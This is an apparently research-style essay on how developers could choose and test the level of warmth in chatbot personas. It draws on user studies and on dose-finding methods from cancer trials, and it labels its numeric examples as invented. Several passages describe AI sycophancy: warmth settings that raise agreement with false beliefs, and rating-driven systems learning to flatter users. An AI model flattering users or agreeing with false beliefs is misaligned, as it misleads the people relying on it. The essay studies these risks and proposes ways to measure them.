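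Unrequested help can also make the work worse. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 finance professionals who valued a company with help from GPT-4o. Using more of the AI's content was associated with better work. But quality was lower where the conversation was cluttered or poorly organised, and the strongest predictor of decline was the model switching to a different task. Less experienced people gained more from the AI's content and lost more from the clutter. The researchers estimated mental load from the transcripts and didn't assign people to different levels of proactivity, so difficult parts of the task may have caused both the clutter and the weaker work.

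The most beneficial dose of initiative could also be higher than the one people choose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which often fewer than 10% of people used optional explanations, and in which many had already misunderstood the question by the time help came. One of the two people who chose silence in Khan's study still wanted the assistant to speak up if they were completely misreading the data. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether frequent help made them less able to work alone.

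## One dose for everyone or a dose for each user

People given the same controls often set them differently. In the study where 16 people explored a dataset with a proactive assistant, some chose immediate help and others chose silence. A dose-response curve doesn't show this variety because it plots the average response at each dose. The dose at the top of the curve is the best single dose for the group, but it may not be anyone's favourite.

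### How an average can mislead

Before their trials, Kirk and colleagues asked participants what they wanted from an AI assistant and sorted them by their answers into Sceptics (44%) and Enthusiasts (56%). The team didn't report a favourite dose for either group, so suppose for illustration that Sceptics like −0.4 best and Enthusiasts 0.6. Suppose also that both groups rate their favourite dose at 70, and that ratings fall by 6 times the squared distance from it, the same curvature as in the earlier quadratic example.

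| Dose | Sceptics | Enthusiasts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 66.6 |
| 0.16 | 68.1 | 68.8 | 68.5 |
| 0.6 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 67.4 |

The average curve peaks at 0.16, the weighted average of the Sceptics' favourite dose (−0.4, weighted 44%) and the Enthusiasts' (0.6, weighted 56%). At that dose Sceptics' ratings are about 1.9 points lower than at their favourite, and Enthusiasts' are about 1.2 points lower. A developer couldn't detect the two groups from the average curve, because it bends exactly as much as each group's curve and would look the same if everyone liked 0.16 best and rated it 68.5.

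With curves of this shape, the average loss from using one dose for everyone equals the curvature times the variance of people's favourite doses. Here the curvature is 6 and the variance is 0.246 (a standard deviation of about 0.5), so the loss is about 1.5 points. If the standard deviation were only 0.2, the loss would be about 0.2 points, and individual doses would hardly be worth the effort.

The average also gives more weight to people whose ratings fall more steeply as the dose moves away from the one they prefer. If the Sceptics' ratings fell twice as steeply, the peak of the average curve would move to about −0.01, even though most people in the example want a much higher dose.

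A flat average can be even more misleading. If each increase in dose makes half of users like a model more and the other half like it less by the same amount, the average doesn't change. A developer might conclude that the dose doesn't matter, even though it affects how much every user likes the model.

### Whether Sceptics and Enthusiasts responded differently

Kirk and colleagues formed the groups using 20 answers from each of the 3,534 people in their two studies. Seven were about the participant's ideal assistant, twelve about attitudes to human-like AI, and one about how likely the participant was to seek companionship from AI. A clustering algorithm then divided people into two groups. Such algorithms can do this even when people's tastes vary smoothly, so the groups may not be distinct types.

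In the first version of their paper, the researchers reported that Enthusiasts scored higher on signs of attachment, often by more than 15 points. They also ran 104 tests of whether an experimental condition affected some groups of people differently from others. None of these results was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Enthusiasts were therefore more attached overall, but the trial didn't establish that they responded differently to the dose. The researchers described Enthusiasts, lonelier people and heavy AI users as more susceptible to the AI's influence. The higher scores are weak support for that, because someone can score higher at every dose and still prefer the same dose as everyone else.

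The trial should have easily detected a gap as wide as the one in the invented example. With those curves, Enthusiasts would rate the positive doses 10.8 points above the negative ones, and Sceptics would rate them 7.2 points below. The two groups would therefore differ by 18 points, and the trial measured the overall effect on liking to within about 2 points. If the peaks were only 0.3 apart, the difference would be 5.4 points, which could easily miss statistical significance after correction for 104 comparisons. But matching the dose to the group would then raise average liking by only about 0.1 points.

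The trial can't show how much people within each group differ in the dose they prefer, because each participant tried only one. To find one person's preferred dose, researchers would need to let that person try several.

*CompanionSim* also found that average ratings of chatbots differed substantially between four countries, but that companionship behaviour changed the ratings by similar amounts in all of them. Reductions in ratings tended to be larger among women, older people and those who used AI less often. A developer probably doesn't need a different dose for each of those countries, though the best dose seems likely to vary somewhat within them.

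### Matching the persona to the user

Many psychologists have found that people are drawn to others who resemble them. If this extends to chatbots, a developer could give each user a persona about as outgoing as they are.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this idea with 1,000 UK adults in an experiment they registered in 2025. Participants completed a personality questionnaire and gave their opinion on a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. They then discussed it for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that was randomly assigned to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

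The table gives the change in each rating, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation closer match between the person and the model.

| Rating | Closer match in opinion | Closer match in personality |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | +0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | +0.16 | −0.05 |

People rated a model higher when it agreed with them, but not when its personality resembled theirs. Introverts and extroverts were about equally satisfied with the extroverted model, while introverts were less satisfied than extroverts with the introverted one. Matching the model to the user on this trait would have given introverts the version that suited them worse.

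Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it harder to keep a conversation going when the model is also reserved. People may also have become used to outgoing chatbots. The prompts may have changed more than extroversion, since the extroverted model also scored higher on agreeableness, conscientiousness and open-mindedness in the researchers' checks. Introverts may therefore have disliked something other than the model's reserve. The experiment used only two levels of extroversion, so it couldn't test whether introverts prefer a moderate dose.

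In the travel-planning study, Rahman and Desai calculated how close each participant's Big Five scores were to the chatbot's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants with closer matches tended to give better ratings on all six measures, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. Taken alone, these correlations seem to favour matching.

But most people's traits aren't extreme, so the medium chatbot was a closer match for most of them. The median match was 0.72 for the medium version, 0.54 for the high and 0.30 for the low. When Rahman and Desai sorted participants by how well they matched their chatbot, 77% of the "Well-Aligned" group had used the medium version. People in that group may have liked their chatbot because it was moderate, whatever their own personality.

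When the researchers controlled for the version people used, a closer match explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust (p = 0.049) and had no significant effect on the other five ratings. One borderline result out of six is weak evidence of a benefit, though the groups of 50 were too small to rule out a modest one.

Matching can also make things worse if the developer misjudges the user. In the invented example, giving someone the other group's favourite dose loses 6 points. Matching would do better than giving everyone 0.16 only if a questionnaire put more than about 75% of people in the right group.

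### Matching the persona to the situation

One person can also want different doses at different times. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that differences between users don't fully explain how people respond to chatbots, and suggests that recent experiences, such as a rejection, probably matter too.

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with eight five-position sliders for qualities such as engagement, vibrancy (liveliness) and serviceability (helpfulness). Each person had three conversations in random order: an informational one about coping with a looming deadline, an emotional one about a nightmare, and one about leading a difficult team, classed as appraisal (help with judging how one is handling something). Participants set all eight sliders before each conversation and could change one after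 each exchange.

The researchers then grouped similar settings. By the end of the emotional conversation, 58% of people had a thoughtful persona that was high in helpfulness, depth, engagement and decency. By the end of the team conversation, 58% had a steadier persona that was high only in helpfulness and decency. In the deadline conversation, about 47% wanted a persona that was high on most of the positive qualities, including vibrancy, while 38% wanted one that was helpful but low on most other traits.

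This is some of the best evidence that people want different personas, because people facing the same problem chose quite different ones. It is weaker evidence about types of situation, since each type had only one scenario, and a talking sandwich may not represent emotional support in general. With 60 people, the exact groups could also change if the study were repeated. Some preferences barely varied, and people consistently valued engagement, decency and helpfulness in all three conversations.

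Many people also changed their minds once the conversation began. In the emotional conversation, 63% of participants moved sliders back and forth, for example by starting high and then lowering them. So the setting someone chooses before trying it may only roughly match what they will want.

### Settings, calibration and learning

The simplest way to give each user their own dose is to let them set it. In December 2025, OpenAI added More, Default and Less settings for ChatGPT's warmth, along with similar settings for enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) links the change to complaints that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than GPT-4o.

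In OpenAI's example, a user asks for tips on preparing for a job interview. The answer begins "You've got this" with warmth set to More, and "Preparation should include company research" with it set to Less. OpenAI says that lowering warmth doesn't make replies shorter or less complete. Warmth and enthusiasm have separate menus, so a user can ask for a kind but calm assistant.

Three positions may be enough. In the invented example, if Less, Default and More corresponded to doses of −0.34, 0.16 and 0.66, people who chose correctly would lose almost nothing. The bigger limitation is that a setting applies to all of a user's chats. Someone who wants warmth when discussing a nightmare and none when fixing a spreadsheet has to change the setting each time or ask for a different tone in the conversation.

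*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to control steering vectors in a study of 14 users. Users set the strength of a preference with a slider in one design, the system set it after a short calibration in another, and the system learned the preference as the user chatted in the third. Participants disagreed about which design was best, so users may need to be able to choose the method of control.

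However, the chatbots in that study adjusted preferences about content, such as how much to spend, not personality. Most people know whether they want a cheap restaurant, but they may not know how much warmth they want until they have tried several doses. That would make a slider harder to set well and calibration or learning more useful.

A system can learn a dose from simple choices. *Choice Vectors* (Watson, 2025) describes a process in which users choose between two options and steering vectors then apply the preferences those choices reveal. To see how this could work for warmth, suppose a user's liking falls off equally on both sides of an unknown peak between −1 and 1. If they prefer a reply at 0.5 to one at −0.5, their peak is above 0. If they then prefer 0.25 to 0.75, the peak is below 0.5. A third choice, between 0.125 and 0.375, narrows the range to a width of 0.25.

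Real choices are much less reliable. For a user whose peak is at 0.2, the last two replies would differ in liking by only 0.15 points out of 100, so the choice would depend almost entirely on the wording of each reply or the user's mood. Finding the exact peak would take very many choices, though small errors near the peak would reduce liking very little.

Larger errors can make a learned dose worse than a common one. Suppose a system's estimates of people's favourite doses have a typical error of 0.6. Using those estimates directly would lose an average of 6 × 0.6², or 2.2 points, compared with 1.5 points for giving everyone a dose of 0.16.

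The system can do better by moving only part of the way from the common dose to the user's estimated dose. The best fraction is the variance of people's favourite doses divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the estimation errors. Here it is 0.246/(0.246 + 0.36), or about 41%. A user whose feedback suggests a dose of 0.8 would get 0.42. The average loss would fall to about 0.9 points. As the system collects more feedback, its errors shrink, so it can rely more on the individual estimate. Bayesian search methods make this adjustment automatically.

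### How far to leave the choice to users

The best argument for user choice is autonomy. How a chatbot speaks to someone is partly a matter of taste, and an adult who wants a cold assistant doesn't have to justify that preference. Users also know things that a developer can't easily measure, such as whether they are grieving or in a hurry. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues found that participants valued having control.

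Participants also rated their trust in the adjustable chatbot at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for their general trust in AI beforehand. But the study had no group with a fixed persona, so the sliders may not have caused the difference. People might trust a chatbot they have just used more than they trust AI in general.

One objection to letting users choose their dose is that they may pick the one that appeals to them now, even if another would serve them better. They can tell that a warm reply is pleasant, but not easily whether the model has become less accurate or more willing to agree with them. If Enthusiasts are the most likely to choose More, the highest doses will also go to the people who are already the most attached.

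Learning a dose from ratings has the same weakness, and users may not notice what the system has learned. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, ratings improved much more when the model shared a participant's opinions than when it shared their personality. A system that tries to raise each user's ratings might therefore learn to agree with them, which would give them less reason to reconsider their opinions. Participants changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them, even though they rated it as less persuasive.

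Preferences may also depend on past exposure. In the four-week trial, people who felt sadder when their weekly chats ended had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the AI someone uses now may partly shape the kind they want later. The finding is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that attachment created the demand. If attachment did create it, a system that learned from users' preferences would be adapting to preferences it had helped to create.

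A more practical objection is that many people may never open the menu. ChatGPT's warmth menu starts on Default, and OpenAI's guide to the settings doesn't say what share of users change it. Laboratory studies are a poor substitute for that figure. In the study of an assistant for exploring complex data, six of ten people shortened the assistant's waiting time, but the slider was part of the tool being tested. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues required participants to set the sliders.

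The benefit of letting users choose depends heavily on what share of them change the setting. If one user in ten changed it in the invented example, and all of them chose correctly, the average loss would fall only from about 1.5 points to 1.3. The default would still determine most of the outcome, so a developer who offers a choice still needs to find a good default.

A reasonable compromise is for developers to set the default and the range, using evidence of what helps users as well as what appeals to them, and let users choose within that range to suit their tastes. Developers could also keep accuracy and willingness to disagree constant across the range, so that users who ask for more warmth don't unknowingly get more flattery.

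### Judging each situation instead of fixing a dose

Some people would reject the search for a fixed dose and argue that developers should teach a model to judge what each situation calls for. A good doctor adjusts her warmth to the patient. She might be brisk with someone who has a sprained ankle and gentle with someone who has cancer.

OpenAI moved in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. OpenAI organised the revised spec around five values: doing what people actually intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care.

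*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the revision also dropped most of the Spec's style rules. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can still direct the model within the limits that OpenAI and developers set, so the approach allows for personal settings.

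It is unclear how much this will change in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. For warmth, the hard cases are often those where kindness and candour conflict, such as when a user is excited about a bad plan.

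Some evidence supports adjusting tone to the situation. In the small-model experiment described earlier, models trained with a tone suited to the topic stayed more honest under pressure than uniformly warm ones. But a fixed dose will do better if the best dose varies little between situations or the model often misjudges them, for the same reason that a common dose can beat a poor estimate of each user's taste.

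A model that uses judgment still expresses some dose in every reply. Suppose graders give two assistants an average warmth score of 50, but one scores about 50 in every conversation while the other scores 80 with grieving users and 20 with people fixing code. The average doesn't show this difference, so a developer who relies on the model's judgment has to measure warmth separately in each kind of situation and check whether users there are better off. The model's judgment also comes from training, and if that training rewards approval, the model may learn that nearly every situation calls for a compliment.

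## How to run a search for the right dose

Suppose a developer wants to choose the default warmth of a general assistant. The current default is 0.3 on a scale like the one in the four-week trial, where participants preferred 0.5. That value is a useful first guess, but the trial used an older model and a vector that also raised sycophancy, so the developer needs a separate study.

### Defining warmth and setting a ceiling

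The developer first writes down which behaviours count as warmth. The definition might include kind wording, interest in the user and enthusiasm, and leave out flattery and agreement. Graders score all of these behaviours separately at every dose, including the ones left out. If flattery rises along with kindness, the developer should change the training examples or prompts until flattery stays level, because otherwise the study will find the best dose of warmth and flattery combined.

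Next, the developer sets a ceiling, the highest dose that participants may receive. To find it, the developer raises the dose in steps within the operating range and, at each step, tests the model's accuracy, its agreement with false beliefs and its replies to people in distress. The developer should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, since people who already like a persona can usually find a reason to excuse its failures.

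A study can test doses somewhat above the limit for release, because participants have consented and researchers can watch for problems. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, every conversation had a button that let participants stop and alert the researchers. Participants pressed it only because of technical faults.

### Why cancer researchers stopped aiming for the ceiling

Cancer researchers have long tested drugs on patients to find the highest dose they can tolerate. In the "3 + 3" design, doctors give a low dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them reacts severely. Two severe reactions at one dose end the escalation, and the dose below becomes the maximum tolerated dose. Such small groups make the estimate imprecise. If a quarter of patients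 would react severely to some dose, the trial moves to a higher one 60% of the time.

Researchers then used the maximum tolerated dose in later trials to test whether the drug worked. This made sense for older chemotherapy, where a higher dose usually did more damage to the tumour. But many newer drugs act on a specific molecule, and a higher dose may add only side effects. Patients also take them for longer, so a mild but constant side effect matters more.

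The US Food and Drug Administration launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses. According to FDA's *Project Optimus*, poorly chosen doses can increase toxicity without adding benefit, or lead patients to stop taking a drug that was helping them. The agency wants companies to randomise patients between several doses early in development. Eglovitch (2024) reported in *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs* that the agency finalised its guidance in August 2024 and considers trials that aim for the maximum tolerated dose outdated. *TODO*, which proposes a design for trials with several doses, attributes part of the problem to short follow-up. It lists three cancer drugs whose doses changed after approval: ceritinib, cabazitaxel and gemtuzumab ozogamicin.

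Warmth is more like the newer drugs than the older ones, because its appeal levels off or falls before the model becomes unsafe, and some of its effects take weeks to appear. The developer can therefore use the ceiling only to decide which doses to leave out of the trial.

### Choosing the doses and running the trial

If the safety tests put the ceiling at 0.9, the trial could use doses of −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. These include the current default and lie on both sides of the expected peak. The coldest dose probably won't perform best, but it helps to estimate the shape of the curve.

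The developer then assigns people to doses at random and keeps each person on the same dose throughout. In a live product, this means randomising by account rather than by conversation, because users would notice if the persona changed every day. If the main question is whether any dose beats the current default, the default group should be about twice as large as each of the other four, since every comparison uses it.

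The trial should measure appeal and benefit several times, including in the first session and after a month. For appeal, participants can rate the assistant and say whether they want to keep it. For benefit, they can answer questions with known answers after discussing them with the assistant, make decisions that researchers can score, and complete wellbeing questionnaires at the start and end of the trial. They could also compare several doses at the end and say which they would want for the next year.

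Drug researchers have tended to neglect patients' own reports. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 491 new trial designs and found only four that used such reports to choose a dose. Persona researchers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and rely on ratings alone, because ratings are easy to collect.

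Before the trial starts, the developer registers one main measure of appeal and one of benefit, because testing ten independent outcomes at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive when there are no true effects. The developer also lists the candidate formulas for the curve, as MCP-Mod requires, and the rule for choosing among them. The planned analysis allows each dose its own trend over time.

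### How many people the trial needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two doses at the 5% level, the number of people per dose is about 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)². With a standard deviation of 20 points:

| True difference in liking | People per dose |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 |
| 3 points | 700 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 6,300 |

A standard deviation of 20 is realistic, because the confidence intervals in the four-week trial imply about that much variation between people, even with around 20 ratings from each. Collecting more ratings per person therefore wouldn't help much. Testing five doses with 1,600 people each would take 8,000 people. If each person had 20 ten-minute conversations at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, the conversations alone would cost about £320,000.

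Letting each person try both doses requires far fewer participants. If people's ratings of the two doses have a correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 800 people in total to detect a 2-point difference, compared with 3,200 if each person tries only one dose. But people who have just met a cold assistant may find the next one warmer than they otherwise would. This design also can't show how a month with one dose affects someone, so it is better for measuring appeal in short sessions than attachment or wellbeing.

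The developer doesn't have to find the exact peak. If liking falls by 6 times the squared distance from the peak, as in the earlier quadratic example, a dose that misses by 0.1 lowers liking by only 0.06 points, and one that misses by 0.3 lowers it by about half a point. Nobody would notice a 0.06-point improvement, and detecting it directly would take about 1.7 million people per dose.

Harm, by contrast, may keep rising through the peak. At the rate in the earlier example, an error of 0.3 in the dose would change sycophancy by about 5 points. Automated tests of harm are also much cheaper than human ratings. A developer with a limited budget should probably accept a rough estimate of the peak and measure harm precisely.

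### Three rules for choosing a dose

These are invented results for the trial and the automated tests. Harm is the percentage of test questions on which the assistant agrees with a user's false belief.

| Dose | Appeal (0–100) | Harm | Appeal − 0.2 × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 62 | 10% | 60.0 |
| 0 | 68 | 13% | 65.4 |
| 0.3 (current default) | 70 | 17% | 66.6 |
| 0.6 | 71 | 23% | 66.4 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 31% | 62.8 |

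Three reasonable rules lead to three different doses:

- Maximise a weighted sum. With the weight of 0.2 used in the last column, the best dose is 0.3.
- Maximise appeal subject to a limit on harm. If harm may not exceed 25%, the best dose is 0.6.
- Take the lowest dose that achieves most of the appeal. If a loss of up to 4 points is acceptable, the best dose is 0.

A team that chose its rule after seeing this table could justify keeping, raising or lowering the default, so the registered plan should include the rule and its numbers.

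People may disagree about how much weight to give harm, but they may not need to agree on an exact value, because the weighted sum here is highest at a dose of 0.3 for any weight between about 0.17 and 0.5.

A limit is easier to agree on, but it treats 24% as no worse than 10%. It also needs a margin for error. With 2,000 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for a harm of 23% runs from about 21% to 25%, so the dose of 0.6 barely passes. With 500 questions, the interval reaches almost 27%, and a careful team would reject that dose.

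The third rule is useful when the trial may have missed some of the harm. If warmth has side effects that take a year to appear, a lower dose will probably reduce them too. But the lower dose will also make the persona slightly less appealing, even if there is no missed harm to reduce.

Drug researchers use the first two rules about equally often. Riviere and colleagues counted 109 designs that trade efficacy against toxicity and 91 that mainly maximise efficacy while keeping toxicity acceptable.

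### What EffTox adds and what carries over

EffTox, a design for small cancer trials, combines a limit with a trade-off. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, describe how they used it to plan a trial of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug, at four doses. Doctors record whether each patient responds to the treatment and whether they have a serious side effect. A statistical model uses these results to estimate the probability of each outcome at every dose. The estimated response rate can rise and then fall as the dose increases. After every three patients, the researchers take three steps:

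1. They exclude doses that almost certainly fail. A dose stays in if it has more than a 3% chance of a response rate above 45%, and more than a 5% chance of a toxicity rate below 40%.
2. They score the remaining doses. The team's formula gives a score of zero to a 40% response rate with no toxicity, a 50% response rate with 40% toxicity, and a 100% response rate with 70% toxicity. Better combinations score higher.
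3. They give the next three patients the dose with the highest score, without skipping over untested doses.

Before the trial, the doctors guessed that 30 mg a day would work for 50% of patients and cause serious side effects in 10%. For 45 mg, they guessed 60% and 25%. Putting these guesses into the formula gives scores of about 0.16 for 30 mg and 0.25 for 45 mg, so the gain of 10 percentage points in response outweighs the rise of 15 in toxicity. The team still decided to start at 30 mg, the lowest dose they expected to work well enough.

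A persona developer can borrow the idea of excluding unacceptable doses first and then scoring the rest with a formula written in advance, but will need larger groups. EffTox can work with 30 patients because the doctors expected response rates to range from 20% to 60%, whereas doses of warmth may differ by only a few points on a 100-point scale. Chatbot developers also have less reason to test three people at a time as they raise the dose, because they can recruit thousands of people and automated tests can reveal many dangerous doses before anyone receives them.

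The timing is also harder for personas. The ponatinib trial could assess both outcomes within eight weeks. Users can say within minutes whether they like a chatbot, but attachment and changes in wellbeing take much longer to measure. A study that waited for both kinds of result before choosing each new dose would be limited by the slower measurements.

### Adaptive search from pairwise choices

The trial described so far uses doses chosen in advance. An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next dose to test, so it assigns fewer people to clearly bad doses. One version only needs people to choose between pairs of replies, which they often find easier than rating each reply, according to *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021).

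González, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, set out such a method. Applied to warmth, it would work like this:

1. Show a user two replies to the same question, written at different doses, and ask which is better.
2. Assume that each dose has a hidden value v, and that the probability of choosing dose a over dose b is 1/(1 + e^(−(v_a − v_b))). Equal values give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.
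3. Fit a Gaussian process to the choices so far. This is a probability distribution over possible curves, and here it assumes that similar pairs of doses give similar results. A choice between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore also provides evidence about 0.3 and 0.5.
4. Calculate each dose's average probability of beating another dose. The dose with the highest average is the current best guess.
5. Choose the next pair. Draw one curve at random from the distribution and take its best dose, then pair it with the dose against which its chance of winning is most uncertain.
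6. Repeat until the budget runs out, and report the best guess.

For step 4, suppose doses of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 have hidden values of 0, 1 and 0.5. Their average probabilities of winning are 32%, 68% and 50%, so 0.3 is the best guess. The random draw in step 5 sometimes picks promising doses that have had little testing, so the search is less likely to settle on a dose too early.

González and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems with known answers. On one with 900 possible settings, it found a good solution within 200 comparisons, while a method that treated the settings as unrelated needed thousands. *qEUBO* (2023) presents a later rule for choosing what to compare and reports a substantial further gain from showing more than two options at once.

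People's choices about warmth will be noisy. Suppose users like the best dose 1.5 points more than a dose half a unit away. If a user's judgment of each reply varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the user will choose the better dose only 54% of the time. Distinguishing that from chance takes about 1,100 choices. Very short searches can go badly wrong. When Bo and colleagues set a chatbot's budget preference from two or three choices, it settled on cheap gifts for a participant who then kept asking for designer ones.

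Adaptive search is most useful when the developer wants to adjust several facets. Four facets with five levels each make 625 combinations, far too many for a trial with fixed groups. Adaptive search is much less useful for slow outcomes, since a search that waited four weeks for each result could run only 13 rounds a year. The doses also change during the search, so a news story about chatbots in the third week could make that week's doses look worse than they are. It makes sense to search the facets adaptively in short sessions first, then compare a few promising versions in a randomised trial with fixed doses.

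### Why choices alone lead to the appeal optimum

The hidden value in step 2 is whatever explains people's choices. Suppose users prefer a warm reply that accepts a false belief to a plain one that corrects it. The method counts each such choice as evidence for more warmth. *qEUBO* proves that under its rule, the expected shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, but that shortfall is measured by the chooser's own preferences. If accuracy plays no part in those preferences, it plays no part in which dose the search selects. Choices between single replies also can't reflect effects that take a month to develop.

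One remedy is to search only among doses that have passed the tests for harm. Another is to ask people to compare outcomes. A panel of users and specialists could choose between a version with an appeal of 70 and a harm of 17%, and one with an appeal of 71 and a harm of 23%. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) describes a method that alternates between such comparisons and tests of new designs. Researchers can then search for the outcomes the panel values, which can include benefit as well as appeal.

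Such choices can also supply the weight for the weighted-sum rule. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use 10 to 100 pairwise choices to estimate how much someone values different qualities of a text, with a range of uncertainty for each estimate. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% ranges contained the true weights about 89% of the time after only 10 or 25 choices. Real people may choose less consistently than the simulations assumed, but a rough range could be enough. In the invented table, a panel would have chosen a dose of 0.3 whether its weight for harm was 0.2, 0.4 or anything in between.

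### Simulated users as a first screen

Language models can also play the users. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations in which people got help with mathematics or writing from nine assistants. They then had GPT-4o play the users and another model rate the assistants. When GPT-4o had a detailed profile of each user's knowledge and writing style, the ratings had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.77 for mathematics and 0.70 for writing, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 without the profiles. The simulations cost less than 3% as much as the human study.

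That is good enough to sort strong assistants from weak ones, but doses of warmth differ from each other much less than the nine models do. The profiles also came from the real users' conversations, which a developer testing a new dose wouldn't have.

Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, used GPT-4o to rerun ten published studies of assistants, several of them on proactivity or personality, and report that the simulations reproduced the core conclusions. But their main measure compared a summary of the simulated results with a summary of the original findings for similarity in meaning. Two summaries can score as very similar even if one reports that people preferred the warm version and the other that they preferred the cold one.

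The most thorough comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It compared 451 people playing customers in 165 airline and shop tasks with 31 simulated users. On a 100-point index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulated users were too cooperative, rarely pushed back when the assistant made a mistake, and rated it too highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users.

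If simulated users added the same number of points to every dose's score, the best dose wouldn't change. But their errors can vary with what the researchers are testing. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users made assistants look worse than they were on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. If simulated users overrated warmth by 2 extra points per unit of dose, the peak of the earlier quadratic would move from 0.32 to 0.48. The large error that Zhou and colleagues found for human-likeness is particularly worrying because human-likeness is closely related to warmth.

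Simulated users are still useful for finding doses at which the assistant breaks down in long conversations, and for testing the study's software and questions. They can probably also help rule out obviously bad combinations of facets. Researchers shouldn't use them to choose between neighbouring doses or to replace a month of real exposure. One test of simulated users would be to give them the five doses that Kirk and colleagues gave to people and see whether their ratings also peak at 0.5.

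### Repeating the search when the model changes

A drug stays the same after approval, but an assistant's underlying model may change several times a year. A steering vector from the old model generally won't work on the new one, and the same prompt may produce a different amount of warmth. The developer has to remeasure the expressed dose and repeat the safety tests for every new model, even if the intended persona hasn't changed.

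Later human trials can sometimes be smaller than the first. The developer could compare the chosen dose with one higher and one lower dose, using about 700 people at each. This would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between any two doses. If a neighbouring dose were clearly better, or the tests showed more harm than before, the developer would run the full trial again. The developer should specify in the registered plan what result would trigger the full trial.

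A new use can call for a new search even when the model stays the same. Riviere and colleagues note that the FDA, in its guidance, asks companies to reconsider a drug's dose when they want to use the drug for another disease or group of patients. Likewise, a developer who has found a good level of warmth for adults typing questions at work should test that level again before using it in a voice assistant for children.
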